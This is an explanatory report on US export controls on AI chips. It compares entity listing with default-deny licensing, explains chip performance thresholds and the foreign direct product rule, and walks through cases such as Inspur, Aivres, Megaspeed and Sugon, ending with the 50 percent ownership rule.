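# Export Controls on AI Chips and Models: Blocking Named Firms Versus Licensing by Default

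## How export controls decide who may buy an AI chip

An export control is a legal limit on selling particular goods, software or technical knowledge to buyers abroad. Governments apply these controls to weapons and to dual-use goods, which are civilian products that armed forces can also use. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Their main target is China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier AI models, both military and civilian.

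A government can keep chips from certain buyers in two ways. It can publish the names of the buyers it objects to and leave everyone else free to buy, or it can ban sales of the chip in general and then approve particular countries and buyers. The United States does both at once, and it has shifted the balance between them several times, most recently in November 2026. The choice may make little difference for a well-known buyer, since officials would refuse a Chinese weapons institute under either method. It matters a great deal for a buyer unknown to officials, who could buy the chip under the first method but would need approval under the second.

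### Four questions about a sale

The EAR start from permission. Under BIS's *Part 736*, the part of the regulations on general prohibitions, anyone may go ahead with a sale unless some provision requires a licence. Ten general prohibitions then carve out the sales that need one. To find out whether any of them applies, an exporter has to establish a handful of facts, which appear in everyday words in BIS's *Part 732*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. (There is a fifth, on conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project, but it matters less for ordinary chip sales.)

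BIS classifies controlled items by code. Each entry on its Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them come under related numbers such as 4A090. Exporters classify their own goods, and BIS will help on request, but an exporter who picks the wrong code still needs any licence the right one would have required. Goods not on the list fall into a residual class, EAR99.

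The exporter then checks the destination. For most listed goods, an X next to a country in a grid called the Country Chart means that the sale needs a licence. For AI chips, the list entry itself gives the destinations, mostly by country group. The most important group for this report is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

The exporter checks the recipient against BIS's lists of named parties, above all the Entity List. For AI chips, the exporter also has to know where the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, is headquartered. BIS confirmed in June 2026 that it still required licences for sales of the most advanced chips to firms headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, even when the firms operate elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered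 Entities* (2026). Finally, the exporter checks how the item will be used, because the United States restricts some uses whoever the user is, such as missile development or a supercomputer in China.

An exporter can identify the item from its datasheet and the destination from the delivery address. The user and the use are harder to establish, because the exporter learns about them largely from the buyer, who may be lying. The general prohibition on forbidden users and uses applies to a seller who acts "knowingly", so a seller whom a buyer has thoroughly deceived may have broken no rule. However, the controls on users and uses can cover far more goods, because BIS can apply them to anything within its jurisdiction, including items too ordinary to have their own entry on the control list.

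### Exports, licences and the presumption of denial

BIS's *Part 734* defines three kinds of movement that the EAR cover. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country. Because the rules cover reexports and in-country transfers, a chip stays under US control long after its first sale. If a Malaysian company resells a server to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer and may need its own licence. Goods that pass through one country on the way to another count as an export to the final destination.

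A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction, and the exporter has to apply for it. A licence exception is a standing permission, set out in *Part 740* of BIS's regulations, for sales that would otherwise need a licence but meet stated conditions. The exporter files no application and, by using the exception, certifies that the sale meets those conditions. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any exception without notice.

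When a sale needs a licence, BIS decides whether to grant one under a review policy set for that requirement. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant shows a reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without presuming refusal. In January 2026 BIS moved certain sales to China from the presumption of denial to case-by-case review, covering chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. It attached conditions, including testing by an independent US laboratory and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to American customers. In its Federal Register notice (2026), BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not presumed. A presumption of denial therefore works partly by discouraging sellers from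 applying, so a count of refused applications will understate its effect.

### Measuring a chip

"AI chip" is not a precise category, so BIS needs a number that separates the chips it worries about from the rest. The number is total processing performance (TPP). It rests on the multiply-accumulate step, D = A × B + C, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model. The formula, as it stands in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

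TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the largest input to the multiplication. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts one multiplication plus one addition as two operations. Datasheets usually count the same way, so TPP is usually the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. For a chip with several processing units, the exporter adds up the results for each unit.

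In an example from BIS, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Chips commonly run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same score at both lengths. If a chip's scores still differ, the highest one counts. Only "dense" speed counts, meaning speed without the shortcut of skipping zeros in the data.

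Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, for example, performs about 989 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits. (Nvidia's headline figure is roughly double because it is calculated with the sparsity shortcut.) Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

ECCN 3A090.a, the paragraph for the most powerful chips, covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. The paragraph also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres, counting only logic made with modern, non-planar transistors. Without the density test, a maker could get around the 4,800 threshold by selling small, fast chips in larger numbers, since three chips with a TPP of 1,600 add up to 4,800.

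Suppose a data-centre chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,000. If its logic covers 300 square millimetres, its performance density is about 6.7 and it falls under 3A090.a. If the logic covers 500 square millimetres, the density is 4 and the chip falls under 3A090.b, a lower band in which exports to fewer destinations need a licence. Neither paragraph covers chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the two bands, replacing the criteria BIS set in 2022.

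TPP is a crude measure because it is a theoretical peak and leaves out how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, which often limits the speed of a large model in use. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its faster memory makes it the better chip for many jobs. To account for this, BIS's January 2026 rule sets ceilings on both TPP (21,000, or about 1.3 H100s) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second).

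### Chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia is an American company, but the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates its H100 chip in Taiwan, and a finished server can go from there to its buyer without entering the United States. The EAR cover goods inside the United States, goods of US origin anywhere, and foreign-made goods in which controlled US content exceeds a set share of the value, 25 percent for most destinations. A chip made in Taiwan may contain no American parts, so a test based on US content can miss it.

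The foreign direct product rule fills the gap. Whether it covers a product depends on the tools and know-how used to make the product, regardless of what it contains. BIS has written several versions for different goods and countries, and the one for advanced chips has three elements.

The first is how the chip was made. To be covered, it must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product. A plant qualifies if a "major component" of it does, meaning any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The equipment can be built outside the United States, as long as it derives from the specified US technology or software. Since leading chip plants depend on American equipment at many stages, a chip as advanced as the H100 is very likely to meet this condition.

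The second element is that the item must fall under 3A090 or one of the related entries, which cover computers and assemblies as well as bare chips. The third is the destination, which can be anywhere in the world, so the text covers Taiwan without naming it. BIS kept this worldwide scope when it rewrote much of its chip policy in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes.

A chip that meets all three conditions is "subject to the EAR", which means BIS has jurisdiction over it. A particular sale may or may not need a licence. To find out, the seller in Taiwan has to work through the same four questions as a seller in Texas.

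### An unknown buyer in Malaysia

These tools can serve either design. The two designs differ in how they treat a buyer the government knows nothing about. Under entity listing, BIS names particular firms or institutes and requires a licence for sales to them, while a sale to anyone else goes through unless another rule applies. Under a default-deny regime, every sale in a class needs a licence unless BIS has approved or exempted the destination or the buyer, so a sale to an unknown buyer stops.

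In a hypothetical case, an eight-month-old data-centre company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, orders 500 H100s from a server maker in Taiwan. Two holding companies own it, and neither the seller nor BIS knows who ultimately owns them. The order form lists the intended use as "cloud services". The chips fall under 3A090.a and the foreign direct product rule puts them within BIS's jurisdiction, so whether the sale can go ahead depends on whether the controls block only named firms or require a licence by default.

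Under pure entity listing, the seller checks the company's name and address against the list and finds no match. If nothing else about the order looks suspicious, the seller ships the servers, and BIS makes no decision about the buyer. If the company is a front for a listed Chinese institute, officials will find out only afterwards, if at all. Their remedy is to add the Johor company to the list, but by then the 500 chips are somewhere else and the owners can register another company.

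Under default-deny, the seller has to apply for a licence before anything ships, and must explain who owns the buyer's holding companies and who will rent the machines. If the answers lack detail, the government doesn't grant the licence. This blocks buyers that are fronts, but a legitimate young business with private investors can also lose months or the whole project simply because it is new.

The same facts are missing under both systems, but the government bears the consequences under entity listing, while the buyer and seller bear them under default-deny licensing.

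US policy has treated real orders like this one in both ways. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for 3A090.a chips everywhere in the world, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. The worldwide requirement was still in the regulation in June 2026, under *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition. BIS did keep enforcing an older requirement for buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. So for most of 2026 the seller had to find out who owned the Johor company, which needed a licence if its ultimate parent was in Shenzhen but not if its owners were Malaysian.

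On 19 November 2026, BIS began requiring licences for these chips in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, in which legally exported goods reach forbidden users. Morrison Foerster reports that the requirement excludes buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. The Johor company does not qualify for this exclusion, so its order now needs BIS approval. A similar start-up in France, which is on none of the restricted country lists, can still buy without a licence unless its ownership, name or plans trigger another rule.

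Real systems therefore combine these approaches. A government can blacklist named firms and also require licences for sales to a whole country, with a rule about parent companies that affects both and exceptions for some buyers. It makes more sense to ask which default applies to a particular sale than to label a country's whole policy.

Either default can miss a forbidden buyer or refuse a harmless one. Entity listing tends to miss forbidden buyers, because it lets unknown buyers through and anyone can set up a new company. Default-deny tends to refuse harmless buyers, or to delay them until they give up. But BIS can also list a firm by mistake, and a front company with convincing papers can obtain a licence. Which error is more common, and which does more harm, are empirical questions. The evidence is uneven because a harmless company that loses its chips has every reason to complain to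 its government, the seller and the press, while a forbidden buyer who has received them will keep quiet.

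## Blocking named firms: the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes and individuals, and some addresses. Listing comes too late in the hypothetical Johor example. In a real case, on 23 November 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, along with six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. US authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted AI chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

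### How a name gets on the list

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury where appropriate. Commerce chairs it, but any member agency can propose a name. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the members vote within 30 days of receiving a proposal unless they all agree to wait, and a majority is enough to add the name. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to two higher interagency bodies and finally to the President. A final decision counts as clearance by every member agency, so BIS can publish the listing without further review.

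Under the formal procedure, a proposal could become a listing in little more than a month, but a vote does not guarantee that BIS will publish anything. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The November additions were all linked to Megaspeed.

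Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a party has acted, is acting, or poses a significant risk of acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. This is far less than a prosecutor would have to prove. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS listed Megaspeed for the "significant risk" that it was or would become involved in diverting chips, without finding that a diversion had taken place.

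The regulation gives examples of conduct that can justify a listing, such as arming terrorists or obstructing an end-use check, in which US officials try to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be. A firm that has done nothing wrong can also qualify if its government persistently keeps the inspectors out. The committee can also list an address that presents a high risk of diversion, which then affects every company using it. Three of the 29 entries in BIS's October *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) were addresses. BIS cannot use this section to list a US person, including a front company incorporated in Delaware.

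### What the notice contains

BIS publishes each listing in the Federal Register. Its March *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) is a typical notice, with 12 new entries. Each entry lists the name, known aliases and addresses, the goods that need a licence and the policy for reviewing applications. The entry for one Inspur company has eight aliases and 19 addresses, including a mirror factory in Hong Kong.

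One of the 12 was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. BIS said the academy had acquired, or tried to acquire, US goods in support of China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The explanation is a few sentences long and cites no particular purchase, date or contract. The committee may well have had such evidence, but a reader of the notice cannot tell how strong it was.

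Firms get no formal warning, because the law lets BIS skip the usual public comment period. The March listings took effect on the 25th, three days before the notice appeared in the Federal Register. A savings clause let goods already on their way to a port on that date continue under the old rules if they were exported before 24 April.

### What then needs a licence

For most entries, including the academy's and Megaspeed's, the licence requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, from an H100 to an office printer that would otherwise need no licence. It applies whether the listed firm is the purchaser, an intermediate or final recipient, or the end user, so a seller cannot avoid it by invoicing somebody else. Almost no licence exceptions are available. American companies can still buy from a listed firm.

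The entry also determines how BIS will treat a license application. The academy's entry sets a presumption of denial, while those for the Inspur companies in the same notice set a flat policy of denial. When BIS announced its September 2025 changes, it described a presumption of denial as the general policy for the list and added that exporters can always apply. Some entries set a more lenient policy.

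BIS can also act without publishing anything. If it sees an unacceptable risk that a buyer is a front for a listed firm, it can send an individual seller an is-informed letter requiring a licence for sales to that buyer. Officials can also give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. Such notice is much faster than a listing, but it binds only the sellers who receive it, so the buyer can try others.

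### Getting off the list

A listed firm can write to the committee's chair and ask for its entry to be removed or changed. BIS (2008) added this right to the regulations in the same rule that widened the grounds for listing. The agencies consider the request on the same timetable as a proposal to add a name, but removal requires a unanimous vote. A single agency can therefore keep a firm on the list unless the others take the dispute to a higher body. The firm has no further appeal under the EAR.

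BIS says the committee also reviews the whole list every year, and BIS removed one Chinese entity in November 2025. Still, the voting rules make a mistaken listing harder to undo than to make. A majority of the committee can list a firm on suspicion, and the firm must then persuade every agency that it is harmless, without having seen the evidence.

### Footnotes for foreign-made chips

An ordinary listing does not cover some chips made abroad. Suppose a listed Chinese company designs a processor and has it made in Taiwan. The processor may contain too little American content to fall under the EAR and be too slow for the direct product rule for advanced chips. The foundry could then ship it without a licence, even though it made the chip with American equipment.

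BIS closes this gap by attaching a numbered footnote to the entry. Each footnote subjects the listed firm to a different version of the foreign direct product rule. Footnote 4, which BIS uses for firms involved in supercomputers and advanced chips, matters most for AI. Its version of the rule depends on who is involved in the transaction and has no minimum chip speed, so it would cover the modest processor.

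In October 2023 BIS gave footnote 4 to two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries then needed a licence to send chips to them or to anyone acting on their behalf, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains. All 12 entries in the March 2025 notice also carry the footnote.

The other footnotes have different targets. Footnote 1 covers Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and its affiliates, with case-by-case review for some technology below the 5G level. Footnote 3 covers buyers connected with the Russian and Belarusian militaries. Footnote 5 covers chipmaking equipment, and whether a sale needs a licence can depend on the country the machine is shipped from and where the shipper's parent company has its headquarters.

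### Two narrower lists

BIS keeps a separate Military End-User List, which the same committee controls. A December 2020 Federal Register notice explains how it works. Exporters needed a licence to send designated goods to China, Russia or Venezuela if they knew the buyer was military. The list names companies that the government has already decided are military, so exporters don't have to work that out themselves. But it is incomplete, and a seller who knows that an unlisted buyer is military still needs a licence. The main difference from the Entity List is that the requirement covers only the designated goods, whereas an Entity List entry normally covers everything subject to the EAR.

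The Unverified List is for buyers that BIS has been unable to check. Exporters can still sell to them, but they cannot use licence exceptions and must get a signed statement from the buyer before shipping goods that need no licence. If the buyer's government keeps preventing an end-use check, the committee can move the company to the Entity List. Doubt about a buyer is enough for the Unverified List, while the Entity List requires at least some specific facts.

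### From weapons programmes to computing

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction, according to FreightWaves' *BIS adds 12 to Entity List*. A decade later, it had only about 200 names. The 2008 rule opened it to parties acting against US security or foreign policy interests more generally. The list grew to about 700 entries by early 2017 and almost 1,400 by late 2020, and now has more than 3,000.

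Computing became a main target in 2019. BIS had listed several Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015, but in May 2019 it listed Huawei, a huge commercial company with customers worldwide. A month later it listed Sugon, a server maker, for building supercomputers used by the Chinese military. Both firms bought large quantities of ordinary components for ordinary products, so the listings affected their civilian business as well as any military work. Huawei could still get chips made abroad with US technology under the original listing, so BIS tightened the restrictions in May 2020 to cover them.

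### The "legally distinct" standard

A listing has traditionally applied only to the legal person it names, not to unnamed affiliates (Linklaters, *Commerce Department Enhances Entity List Restrictions*). A separately incorporated subsidiary is a distinct legal person, so a seller can supply it without an Entity List licence even if the listed firm owns all its shares.

The subsidiary can therefore buy for itself. If it buys servers and passes them to its parent, the listed parent is the end user and the sale needs a licence. A branch office that is not separately incorporated is part of the listed firm. A seller, however, may receive identical orders from a subsidiary buying for its own data centre and one buying for its parent.

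The standard is also why BIS needed several entries for the Megaspeed group. One of the listed companies, Speedmatrix in Malaysia, is a wholly owned subsidiary of Megaspeed International, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). Listing only the Singapore parent would have left Speedmatrix free to buy. In its September 2025 Affiliates Rule, BIS dropped the standard for foreign companies at least half owned by listed firms. It then suspended that rule, most recently until 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

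An advantage of the old approach is that a seller can search a published list for a name in seconds. A small exporter cannot realistically trace the shareholders of every foreign customer.

### What a list of names does well and badly

The best argument for listing is that it leaves other trade alone. BIS can cut off one server maker in Jinan without requiring paperwork from a hospital in the same city. It must first point to facts about that server maker. The burden falls mainly on the listed firm and its suppliers.

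People whom US law does not bind can also respond to a listing. The day after the Megaspeed announcement, Malaysia's trade ministry said the country's investment authority would advise every data-centre operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, as Faisal reports. This advice went further than the listing itself, because renting out floor space is not an export of US goods.

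The weakness of the Entity List, as in the Johor example, is that the committee cannot list a company officials have never heard of. Even a known suspect can keep buying while officials gather facts. Megaspeed had been under investigation for about two years before BIS listed it, and the Entity List did not restrict its purchases during that time, although other licence requirements could still apply.

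Listed names can also go out of date. Tenco Technology went on the list in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. It changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS had to amend the entry each time. Koren and Spicher (2026), who describe this case in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, argue that a list loses value when it stops growing, because buying networks keep moving to new intermediaries. They calculate that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. It made none between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing, after a summit between the US and Chinese presidents eased the two countries' trade dispute. Because each listing is a public accusation against a named company, it is easy to postpone when relations are delicate.

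The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sees the same weakness in US chip policy before October 2022. For years the United States blocked chip sales to customers openly tied to the Chinese military but let Chinese commercial firms buy the same chips. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* concludes that this stopped direct sales to the military but mostly failed to stop shell companies buying on its behalf. The paper's judgement about this hidden trade comes without a count of the chips involved, but it fits how the list works.

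### What happens to a listed firm's purchases

Direct measurements of how a listing affects a firm's purchases are scarce and hard to interpret. A firm whose recorded imports fall may be buying less, or it may be buying through someone else.

Huawei increased its purchases before the tighter restrictions on foreign-made chips took full effect in September 2020. It bought heavily from suppliers including TSMC and Samsung, and built up one and a half to two years' worth of chips and components for its telecoms and server businesses. Its smartphone business then shrank, partly because it had also lost Google's services. The case suggests that a listing that also covers foreign-made chips can hurt even a very large company, but that a company with cash and a few months' warning can delay much of the damage.

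Chinese buyers responded similarly to Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment, which the two governments announced in March 2023 and began enforcing that summer. China imported $5 billion of this equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. Those controls covered types of equipment rather than named firms, but they show the value of a listing that takes effect without warning.

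There is better evidence on how listed firms adapt. In *Geopolitical tensions with the US accelerate Chinese firms' leveraging of science*, Junhan Wang, Xibao Li and Yanbo Wang (2026) found that Chinese companies drew more on scientific papers in their patents, and published more papers themselves, after being listed. We can't infer much from this about how many American chips they managed to buy, but it suggests that one long-run effect of listing is to push firms towards developing their own technology.

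Koren and Spicher count seven US export enforcement actions in 2026 up to late June, six of which involved Entity List violations. This could mean that sellers often break the Entity List rules, or that selling to a listed firm is the easiest violation to prove.

### Lists in other countries

When BIS lists a Chinese chip company, a Dutch or Japanese supplier may be able to make the sales that US firms lose, unless the US direct product rules cover its goods. The supplier's own government may be unable to stop it. The multilateral agreements behind most allied export controls have no counterpart to the Entity List, and CSIS found in early 2025 that the European Union and its members could block exports to named firms only through sanctions. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could restrict exports to named buyers, but on narrower grounds than the United States. Japan's list, for example, covered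 weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses.

At that point no ally had publicly used such powers against Chinese AI and chip companies the way the United States had. Taiwan did so in June 2025, when it added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its own list. Limited legal authority only partly explains the allies' caution, since the Netherlands and Japan controlled chipmaking equipment in 2023 under existing laws.

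China has two lists of its own. In June 2026 its commerce ministry put 10 American entities on its export control list, including the rare-earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the ministry banned exporters from sending them dual-use goods and barred anyone in any country from passing Chinese-origin dual-use goods on to them. Exporters had to halt shipments immediately. The ministry presented the move as a response to Washington adding Chinese firms to a separate list of companies linked to China's military.

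China's unreliable entity list goes further, because it can stop trade in both directions. In April 2025 China used it to bar 11 American entities from trading with China or making new investments there. China later suspended measures against some of them as part of its trade talks with Washington. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports a further two-month suspension from 10 November, which ends at the same time as the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

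## Subsidiaries, renamed firms and the 50 percent ownership rule

While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, an Entity List entry applies only to the company it names, not to others in the same corporate group. After BIS listed the Chinese server makers Inspur and Sugon, companies with close ties to each kept buying American technology for years.

### Inspur and its American arm

BIS put Inspur Group on the Entity List on 2 March 2023. Chip industry insiders said at the time that companies were trying to work out whether they had to stop supplying Inspur's subsidiaries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units*. Under the "legally distinct" standard, suppliers did not have to stop if the subsidiary was buying for itself. Other rules already restricted sales of the fastest AI chips to any buyer in China, but the subsidiaries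 could still buy more ordinary components.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not name six of Inspur's subsidiaries until March 2025, two years later. They included Inspur Electronic Information Industry, the group's Shenzhen-listed server business. BIS said the six had contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American goods. Free Malaysia Today reports that Inspur did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of using military issues as a pretext to politicise trade.

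The six did not include Inspur's California company, formerly called Inspur Systems. In August 2023, five months after the parent's listing, the Shenzhen company's interim report called its wholly owned US distributor Aivres Systems. Its next annual report, in April 2024, did not mention Aivres or any American operations, according to Asia Times. The staff and offices stayed the same, according to Eastern Mirror's account of a September 2026 New York Times investigation.

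Reporters for that investigation reviewed thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts. They found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, or roughly $240 million a month. More than $3 billion of it was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars companies from selling to China.

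The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) traced more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. Most came from Aivres. One shipment, flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur in June 2024, held $25.4 million of servers with H800 chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that Aolani, a cloud company in Southeast Asia, was buying about 500 Blackwell systems containing some 36,000 chips from Aivres for the Chinese company ByteDance to use in Malaysia (The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*, 2026).

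Aivres also sold 32 server racks, with about 2,300 Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for around $100 million. Indosat bought them after Aivres helped it sign up a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, as a client. Accounts of the Journal's investigation disagree about where the racks went. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that they went to China, while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that an operator in Jakarta runs them for INF Tech. Jakarta is more plausible, because export lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US rules, which an unlicensed shipment of Blackwell chips to China would have broken. INF Tech said it did no research with military applications.

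The $5.6 billion is the value of goods exported from the United States to Southeast Asia, although Eastern Mirror treats the whole sum as technology supplied to China. Much of what was exported went to data centres in Malaysia that rent computing power to Chinese customers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, according to the Times.

### Why Aivres could buy

Legal experts told The New York Times in 2025 that Aivres can buy Nvidia's chips freely because it is based in California and records its sales as an American company. A sale from Nvidia to Aivres inside the United States is not an export. When Aivres then ships a server to Malaysia, Aivres is the exporter, and the Entity List matters only if a listed firm is on the receiving side. Megaspeed was not on the list either until BIS added it in November 2026.

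US law bars anyone, anywhere, from buying restricted products on behalf of a listed company, so the legality of Aivres's business depends partly on whether it acts for itself or for Inspur. Outsiders cannot settle that from shipping records. Four federal officials told the Times that officials had begun looking into it, but they did not say how far the inquiry had got.

Inspur and Aivres did not respond to the Times in 2025 or 2026. According to Asia Times, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said the company did not support diversion, sold to well-known partners and worked with them to comply with US rules. In November 2026, Nvidia's website still listed Aivres as an "elite" partner, its highest tier.

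Sources disagree about who owns Aivres. The Shenzhen company wholly owned it in August 2023. By November 2025, the Journal put Inspur's stake in Aivres at 33 percent, according to Asia Times, but PC Gamer says Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company. The Times, citing the data company WireScreen, calls Aivres Inspur's US subsidiary. Some Chinese commentators say, without citing an official announcement, that Aivres is now wholly controlled by China Greatwall Technology, a state-owned company that is not on the Entity List.

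### Sugon and Nettrix

BIS listed Sugon in June 2019. That December, Nettrix, a new server maker, set up in Beijing. All of its top executives had come from Sugon, the Times reported in August 2024, and they still shared a complex in Kunshan, near Shanghai, with Sugon and other companies belonging to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Asia Times. Nettrix sold servers with Intel and Nvidia chips and Microsoft software to Chinese organisations under US sanctions. *Sugon spin-off helps China evade US chip bans*, in Semiconductor Packaging News, reports that its customers included universities with defence laboratories and that Nettrix denied violating sanctions.

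The American suppliers had dealt with Nettrix legally, as Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report* explains. Nettrix was not on the list, so they could sell it anything that did not need a licence for China in general.

Asia Times describes Nettrix as a company set up to get around sanctions. The timing and the shared premises make it less likely that Nettrix started entirely independently, but they don't prove that Sugon was behind it. Engineers do leave large firms to start rivals, and they have a good reason to leave when their employer has just lost its American suppliers.

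BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, more than five years after its founding and nearly eight months after the Times report. BIS cited the company's part in developing exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion operations per second, and said Nettrix had provided Sugon with significant manufacturing capacity. It did not mention evasion. In the same notice, BIS listed Suma Technology and Suma-USI Electronics on the same grounds. Sugon had sold a 30 percent stake in Suma a month after its own listing, according to Asia Times.

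### The 50 percent test

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. It extended the restrictions on listed firms to any foreign company in which those firms owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. The rule covered owners on the Entity List and the Military End-User List, and some people and companies under Treasury sanctions. BIS borrowed the threshold from the Treasury's sanctions office, which has long applied a similar test to companies that sanctioned people own.

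BIS did not publish the names of the companies the rule covered, so a seller had to find out who owned its customer and calculate from the ownership stakes whether the rule applied.

Stakes held by different listed firms add up, even if the firms are unrelated and do not act together. If listed firm A owns 30 percent of a company and listed firm B owns 25 percent, the company is covered because together they own 55 percent.

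Indirect ownership works link by link. Once listed firms own at least half of a company, the company is itself covered, and any stake it holds in another company counts in full:

Share that counts = stakes held by listed firms + stakes held by covered companies

If the result is 50 percent or more, the company at the end of the chain is also covered. In these examples, A and B are listed, M is an unlisted company in the middle, and X is the buyer. The result can be very different from A's economic interest, which is the share of X's profits that would reach A through the chain.

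| Ownership | Share that counts | Economic interest of listed firms in X | Is X covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A owns 30% of X, B owns 25% | 30 + 25 = 55% | 55% | Yes |
| A owns 50% of M, M owns 50% of X | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| A owns 49% of M, M owns 100% of X | 0% | 49% | No |
| A owns 60% of M and 20% of X, M owns 30% of X | 20 + 30 = 50% | 38% | Yes |
| A owns 33% of X | 33% | 33% | No |

The second and third rows show how sharp the cut-off is. A listed firm with a quarter of the economic interest in X brings X under the rule, while one with nearly half does not, because it owns only 49 percent of the first company in the chain. The method's advantage is that a seller can stop tracing a branch of the ownership chart at the first company that is neither listed nor covered.

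A covered company is subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of its listed owners. Suppose listed firm A owns 30 percent of a company and listed firm B owns 25 percent. If BIS reviews applications for A case by case but has a policy of denial for B, the company gets the policy of denial, even though B has the smaller stake. If B's entry carries footnote 4, the company also falls under the footnote 4 foreign direct product rule.

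### A one-third stake, and a company in California

If Inspur owns 33 percent of Aivres directly, it is 17 points short of the threshold. Another listed firm with a 17 percent stake would make up the difference. If Inspur instead owns a third of Aivres's parent, then nothing counts, because the parent is not covered. (This changes if the parent is itself on the Entity List. Its whole stake in Aivres would then count.)

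The rule covered only foreign affiliates, so it would not have applied to Aivres, an American company, even if a listed firm owned every share. BIS also cannot use its ordinary listing power against a US person, so it would have had to act against the purchases in some other way, for example by proving that Aivres was buying for Inspur.

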